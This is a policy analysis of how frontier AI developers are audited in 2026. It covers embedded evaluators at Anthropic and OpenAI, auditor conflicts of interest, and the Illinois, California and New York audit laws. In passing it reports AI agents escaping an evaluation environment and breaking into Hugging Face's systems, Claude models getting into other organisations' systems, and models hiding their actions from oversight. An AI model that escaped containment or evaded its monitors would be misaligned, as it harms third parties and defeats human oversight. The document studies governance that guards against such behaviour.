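California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the definition covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were in an evaluation, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in, so on this reading the Act did not require a report.

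Exempting evaluations from reporting rules makes sense when the tester provokes bad behaviour on purpose. Without an exemption, a developer would have to report every test that found a danger, and might run fewer tests. The exemption works badly when agents leave the test environment and attack another company's computers. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the exemption on whether the effects stayed inside the test environment, rather than on whether a test was under way.

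Other laws may still apply. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it starts months after the event, when some of the evidence may be gone.

### Anthropic's evaluators

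Outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model, or from weak procedures around it. OpenAI's statement about message boards supports the argument about timing. An evaluator who was inside the company in May and looked in the right place might have seen agents using the boards two months before the break-in.

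On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The signatories still had to settle what such an evaluator could see and publish.

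Anthropic named the large consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report. The terms it announced for METR on 15 October were much more specific. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

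The METR team cannot see customer data or privileged communications with lawyers. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may work for its competitors. It says it will generally share these details, after internal approval, if they are necessary for an assessment. METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto a report and can redact only narrow categories of information that the two sides defined in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

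Few evaluators get these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers:

- On the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.
- METR is so far the only evaluator on the top tier, with access close to an employee's.

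Accenture must therefore be on one of the lower two, although it was the first evaluator that Anthropic named.

METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no findings from that investigation. The investigation will be a useful comparison with the OpenAI inquiry, since METR now has a team inside the company.

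### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two sides are still negotiating a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
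- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than to auditing. The other three can produce evidence for an audit, but all will examine particular models or tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission. A second Transluce assessment, which both sides intend to start in early 2027, would come closest to such a check because it would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

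Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. The table compares them with those of the two METR projects.

| | METR's Hugging Face inquiry | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people with desks in the office | Six people for four months |
| Subject | One incident, between dates OpenAI chose | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert their own training or oversight |
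| Contact with staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can withhold | Anything outside the agreed scope | Customer data, legal advice and, in most cases, model architecture | Information that is too sensitive, commercially secret or technically hard to provide |
| What the company can cut from reports | Any non-public information | Only categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

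Critics focused on the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with a safety complaint would have to let the company know first.

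Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers still won't know what information is missing. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out a similar problem with evidence that OpenAI redacts, because other researchers may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

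OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Their access to unreleased models, training checkpoints and training data goes well beyond the black-box testing that most outsiders had a year earlier. It is still much less than an employee has, although Altman had promised employee-like access.

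### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

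Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, and that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, Reuters had seen a contract for earlier evaluation work that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

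The terms have varied even within one company. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August, which overlapped with the Hugging Face inquiry. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. Unlike in the Hugging Face report, METR could not tell readers where OpenAI had made redactions.

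The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But commercial secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. A description of how a model learned to hide its actions, for example, may also reveal how the developer trained it.

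Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer would make employees less willing to speak freely. A ban on working at two developers would further limit the choice of evaluators when few organisations can do the job. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems better because it keeps the embedded team's work hidden even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

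### Accenture and the open letter

Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A critical report could therefore damage a business that Accenture earns money from.

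A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, more than 200 people signed the letter, which also calls for broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. Accenture also has a practical advantage, since it could probably supply more people than a small non-profit. But when Anthropic announced the METR team, it listed independence from the company, including financial independence, among its requirements for evaluators. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Its staff may do good technical work on problems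 that Anthropic wants to find, but their favourable verdict on Anthropic as a whole should carry less weight than METR's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) gives the company's reason as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

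Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising their contracts. It announced the contracts a month later.

The two accounts may not contradict each other. An employee who gives an investigator uncleared information may be both helping the investigation and breaking confidentiality rules. Outsiders can't judge from the public statements whether dismissal was fair, because that depends on what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, anyone at OpenAI who considers talking to an assessor now knows what happened to Korbak. A written guarantee that staff can speak to assessors without punishment would help, particularly if it also covered those not on OpenAI's approved list.

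### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem with a single incident.

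Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. In the United States most of their findings stay confidential, but they can still be effective because they don't need public pressure to get a problem fixed. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Publication is its main way of influencing a company that ignores its advice, so an evaluator without the right to publish would have much less power than a bank examiner with the same access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

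Nuclear power offers a stronger model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Plant owners have to let them in, and the commission publishes their reports. An owner who dislikes a report can't replace the inspector or negotiate a narrower inspection the next year. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with each one separately.

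## Accrediting, paying and requiring auditors

Evaluators who want a developer to invite them back have a reason to soften their reports. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Being paid by the company it audits adds to the pressure on an auditor to be lenient. If an audit costs $1 million and the auditor expects the company to hire it every year for five years, a harsh first report puts $4 million of later income at risk, even if nobody at the company ever mentions this.

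### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and also sold it consulting. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions from the consulting and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

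The Enron scandal is a reason to doubt that reputation alone will keep AI auditors honest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a worldwide reputation to protect, and the scandal ended its auditing business in 2002. The people who manage a client's account gain personally from keeping the client, while a scandal damages the whole firm.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. A developer could similarly ask several evaluators how they would approach an audit and hire the least demanding one.

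Assessors can have conflicts of interest that are harder to see than a fee. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company to become assessors may still own shares in it, which they often can't sell for some time. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Many assessors are small organisations, so losing one contract could hurt them far more than it would hurt a large accounting firm.

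Changing who pays would not remove all of the pressure on auditors. METR took no fee for its inquiry at OpenAI, yet concern about future invitations still influenced its report. A developer can punish an unpaid evaluator by withholding access, so payment reform would work much better if auditors also had a legal right to access.

### Separating the fee from the client

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an AAL-2 audit at roughly $1 million or more, so even the lowest contribution would pay for several. There would then be a shortage of qualified people rather than money.

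A non-profit would run the fund with advice from companies and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. Siegel-Singh also favours pooled payment but wants governments to contribute. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. The main weakness of the proposal is that companies could stop contributing. A single developer could no longer punish an auditor by refusing to pay, but the contributors would still share an interest in cheap audits and lenient rules.

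A compulsory levy would solve the first of these problems. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers already have to pay a proportionate share of the cost of running the office that supervises them. That levy funds the regulator, but a state could collect money for audits in the same way. The auditors would then depend on politicians, who might cut the budget or want a favourable report on a company that employs many voters.

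With either source of money, somebody other than the developer could assign the auditor. Random assignment from an approved list would prevent a developer from picking a lenient firm and give the firm little reason to please a client it might never work for again. But random assignment works best with many similarly skilled firms. AI auditing has few firms, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one in server security. For now, a more practical approach would be for the fund to pick a team by its skills and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as the team's recent work for a rival.

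Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation makes it harder for assessors and the company to grow too close, but it also means that each new team has to learn from scratch how the developer works.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Disclosure is the easiest to introduce, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic still has to guess how much that affected Accenture's report.

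Cooling-off periods remove some conflicts of interest, but they can also exclude qualified auditors, because many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier developer have worked for one. It seems reasonable to bar them from auditing their former employer for a year or two, but a ban on auditing any developer would drive them out of a profession that badly needs them.

### An auditor of auditors

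Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that an auditor might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risks. They also want a body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to check that accredited auditors do their work properly.

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that registers these auditors, sets standards for them and inspects samples of their work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its rules. Brundage and colleagues want the government to have final approval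 of the AI equivalent's standards, but they also want that body to be able to change its methods as quickly as a private organisation could.

Inspectors from such a body could review some finished audits, without repeating every one, to see whether the evidence on file supported the verdict. For example, they might check whether the auditor had sampled the logs at random or confirmed that the model it tested was the one in use. They would also need to look at the auditor's finances and computer security, because one careless firm could leak the secrets of several developers. If an auditor had run its tests in an enclave and kept the code and questions, the inspectors could rerun the tests with fairly little work.

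If an auditor's work was poor, the accrediting body could publish its criticisms, fine the auditor, order it to redo the work or withdraw accreditation. Withdrawal is a severe penalty in accounting because listed companies have to use a registered auditor. It would matter much less in AI if developers could still hire anyone.

Even a well-designed body can be influenced by those it oversees. The PCAOB needs staff who understand auditing, and the large firms it inspects are obvious places for them to work next. KPMG, one of those firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using this information and because its staff had cheated on training exams.

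An AI oversight body would probably face the same problem sooner, because it would recruit from a much smaller pool. It could choose audits for inspection at the last moment and temporarily bar its staff from joining firms it inspects. Established auditors might also use accreditation to keep out competitors. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). That is a sensible test of competence, but a new firm can't build such a record if developers give access only to accredited firms.

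### What the law requires

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. California has laws about auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, and New York requires disclosure.

| Law | Who is covered | What is checked | Who checks | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks and disclosure; internal controls | A third party that the developer hires | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
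| California, SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Auditors, including those the state designates | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors | The auditors themselves | The state, through a registry | Rules on independence, transparency and integrity |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds as in Illinois | Published frameworks, reports and incidents; no compulsory audit | A state office | The Act and the developer's own framework |
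| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's risks and how the developer manages them | The developer, with independent assessors in some situations | The Code, for developers that sign it |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

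The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw.

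Much of the auditor's job is to check whether the developer follows its own framework, in which it decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how it will respond. An auditor could therefore find that a company complies fully with a weak framework. Still, auditing improves on self-reporting, because today outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its published framework.

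Auditors would receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The developer could restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site. The engrossed text doesn't mention compute records or access to model weights, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary. A developer that didn't declare a frontier model would probably break the law, because its framework has to cover its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. But the auditor would have no explicit power to trace chips to find such a model.

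The independence rules are also open to interpretation. The auditor and the developer may not have a "financial interest" in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act's definitions don't specify whether a financial interest means only share ownership or also a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. The ban on result-based fees also doesn't cover the $4 million in the earlier example, because the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

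The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. METR has better terms at Anthropic, where it can object publicly to excessive redactions.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. An AAL-2 audit costs about as much as that fine, so a developer that cared only about cost might risk the fine. The embarrassment of openly breaking the law will probably deter developers more than the fine does.

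California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, concern the supply of auditors. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measures and methods. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an auditor, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements, bad record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

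Under SB 813, a designated auditor may take payment from the company it audits at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the findings. It must report each year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The bill expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated auditor.

CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that this version would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

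California is building an accreditation system that no developer has to use, while Illinois requires an audit but only "demonstrated competence" from the auditor. The two could complement each other if Illinois developers chose auditors that California had designated. They don't have to, but a developer that did could cite the designation if its choice were challenged.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act required third-party audits, but the final version omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. From 1 January 2027, large developers have to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they have to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of involvement.

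New York can, however, fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that promises outside tests in its framework therefore has a legal reason to carry them out, but for the same reason a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible.

The state is also opening a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review developers' frameworks. The centre is closer to an assigned auditor than anything in the Illinois law, because developers don't choose it. How much it can find will depend on whether developers have to give it non-public information.

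The European Union gives developers the main duty to evaluate any general-purpose model with systemic risk. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice also requires an independent assessment in certain situations. Signing the Code is voluntary. The AI Act separately requires certain high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois law with this act. It also cites Vietnam, which requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. Vietnam's rule deals better with changing products than an annual audit does, but it covers particular high-risk systems rather than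 a whole developer.

### Bills, pledges and talks

A federal law could replace this patchwork. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would write AI testing requirements into US law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September 2026 for a committee vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more willing to pass it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes new majorities that promise federal action on AI.

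Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a developer could comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a federal law required testing but not audits, the Illinois audit requirement would still apply unless Congress expressly overrode state law.

The pledge of outside auditing in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding, so a signatory could hire a weak auditor without breaking the law. The pledge may still matter if customers or investors start asking for the auditor's report.

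Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has its own. The AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments does not itself give anyone the right to inspect a developer. To verify an agreement, the two countries would first have to decide whose inspectors each would admit, which is harder than deciding which audit firm an American company should hire.

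### Liability, insurance and public contracts

Developers may also accept audits because they could benefit from them, for example by gaining protection in court. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model later injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

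This kind of safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek the least demanding certifier. An injured person would have to overcome the presumption without knowing what happened inside the company. The legislature dropped the clause. If an audit meets a standard identified under the final law, it is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. That seems fairer, because a court can give a careful audit more weight than a superficial one, but it makes the benefit to the developer much less certain.

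An audit can also harm the developer. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that regulators may use an audit report to decide what to investigate, and that the report may become evidence against the company. It also advises them to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. If developers send their most awkward documents through lawyers, auditors may see fewer of them.

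Brundage and colleagues recommend a different safe harbour, which would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. It would help outsiders such as the New York University researchers who received a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook. But broad protection could also shield an auditor whose carelessness let a thief steal a model's weights, so Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on the auditor's conduct and to leave no gap in liability.

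Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to AI developers that pass credible audits. Insurance has encouraged inspections before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It was the first of what became the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

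Boilers were much easier to insure, however. They exploded one at a time, so an insurer could collect premiums from many owners and pay the few who had accidents. A flaw in a widely used AI model could harm all of its users in the same week, and insurers have few past losses to base prices on. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that could not pay for such a disaster would have little reason to insure for the full amount. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are difficult to insure because they are systemic, and they call for strong liability laws to support insurance.

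Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on those requests quickly. They also recommend that governments require AI suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, and make audits a condition of public contracts. The conditions would be strictest in areas such as health and defence.

A government can make audits a condition of its next procurement contract without a new law on AI developers. But a company that doesn't need the contract can ignore the condition, and a ministry that urgently wants the best model may waive it. A contract for one product also gives the government little power over models the developer uses only internally.

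### Auditing before there is a standard

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are just for show. Both could be right, because how much good a legal requirement does depends largely on how strict a standard auditors apply.

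The Illinois Act uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" for AI audits but doesn't define it. In accounting, the phrase refers to written rules that the profession has built up over decades, and frontier AI auditors don't yet have comparable rules. California's criteria for auditors are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty to audit begins. Auditors will need time after that to apply for designation, and criteria for choosing an auditor won't necessarily settle how many logs to sample or how much unexplained compute to tolerate. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether it should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers.

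Without a standard, auditors could reach different verdicts under the Illinois test of whether a developer has "substantially complied". Suppose a company's framework promises 20 safety tests before each release, but the company runs 19 and skips the one on biological weapons because the specialist was unavailable. One auditor might count the tests and find substantial compliance, while another might call the omission a material deviation because of what that test was for. Both could defend their verdicts under the Act, and the company could ask each how they would judge such a case before deciding which to hire.

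## Should technical governance researchers work on this next?

Someone who can test a model, estimate the computing power behind it or secure a server has many other useful problems to choose from. The case for choosing auditing infrastructure has five premises:

- Governments and companies are asking for audits that today's tools can't deliver.
- The missing parts are technical.
- People who work on compute governance (rules and checks based on computing power), evaluations and security already have the skills.
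- Few people do this work.
- The same tools would serve domestic rules and international agreements.

These premises reflect a hope that better measurement will lead to better rules, as it has in other industries. Governments could set fuel economy standards for cars because laboratories could measure fuel use repeatably, by running each car on rollers that imitate a road. But a regulator can buy a car and test it without asking the manufacturer. To test a model that an AI developer uses only internally, an auditor needs the developer's consent or a legal right of access as well as the equipment, because the model is not for sale.

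### Demand for audits

Demand for AI audits grew quickly in 2026, with the Illinois law, the White House accord and the joint statement that nearly 30 countries supported. Jefferson Public Radio cites a spring survey in which roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models. But the supply is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR in September 2026 that there were a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

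Part of what evaluators lack is time. OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators follow voluntarily, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Better tools might have let SecureBio do more in four days, but they would not have given it more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should specify how extensive evaluations must be.

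Tools are a more serious limit when the question is whether a developer has trained another model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly so that outsiders could confirm that AI companies were slowing down. An embedded evaluator can ask about training runs, but ruling out an undeclared one takes a full account of the developer's compute, which no outside auditor is known to have produced for a frontier developer. The premise about demand is therefore strongest for claims about compute and hidden models. Evaluators checking claims about testing mostly lack time and rights rather than tools.

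### How much of the gap is technical

Brundage and colleagues name three obstacles to audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest assurance levels. For each obstacle, they describe one solution that relies on people and one that relies on technology.

| Obstacle | People and procedures | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the developer withheld nothing important | Rewards for whistleblowers | Compute accounting and proofs of training |
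| Keeping conclusions up to date | Auditors embedded in the company | One-way data links that signal when a data centre's work changes |
| Protecting secrets | Background checks, and dividing sensitive information among auditors | Cryptography, AI-written summaries, and hardware that records only certain facts |

Companies could use everything in the middle column now, and METR's team at Anthropic is an example. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with far fewer documents.

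Brundage and colleagues expect that methods that rely on people won't scale fully, because vetting auditors takes so much effort. These methods also work better for auditing a company than a rival state, which can choose loyal staff and prepare them for interviews. The premise that the missing parts are technical is therefore about half right for company audits and mostly right for treaties. A researcher who wants to improve next year's company audits might achieve more by drafting a standard contract with interview rights than by designing a new proof system.

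### Do the skills carry over?

*Technical governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance. 80,000 Hours expects the number of third-party auditors to grow as more AI rules take effect. It also reports that policy organisations in Washington often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science, because much of the work is explaining technical ideas to others.

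Building audit equipment takes more specialised experience. Abbey Chaver of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving shortlisted five neglected problems in AI security, including verifying how developers use their computing power. Chaver thinks they most need mid-career security engineers, people who have worked on the hardware and systems that run AI, and people who can write standards and get companies to adopt them. An evaluation researcher already knows enough statistics to check whether a live service has changed. A compute governance researcher can set rules for counting FLOP, but will need an engineer who knows high-speed networks to design a network tap for a data centre.

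Lower pay makes these engineers hard to recruit. 80,000 Hours warns that policy organisations and governments pay much less than frontier developers, and that the gap widens with seniority. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

Newcomers can't easily fill the gap either. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Technically strong candidates for governance jobs often didn't understand how government institutions work, although few of the interviews covered governance. There is at least one training route into auditing itself, in which Brundage and Patricia Paskov of AVERI mentor researchers for an hour or two a week, according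 to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

The evidence on talent is less independent than it looks. Coefficient Giving employs Chaver, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and donates to MATS. All three also have reasons to encourage people to enter the field. MATS's finding about supervisors is still credible because it counts against simply recruiting more beginners.

### How many people work on it

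Some time after November 2025, Chaver estimated that about 120 people were working on the five shortlisted problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time workers. Some 20 to 30 of them worked on verifying training and inference in data centres, which would equal about 7 to 15 full-time workers if they gave the same share of their time as the rest. By comparison, Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people were working on securing critical infrastructure.

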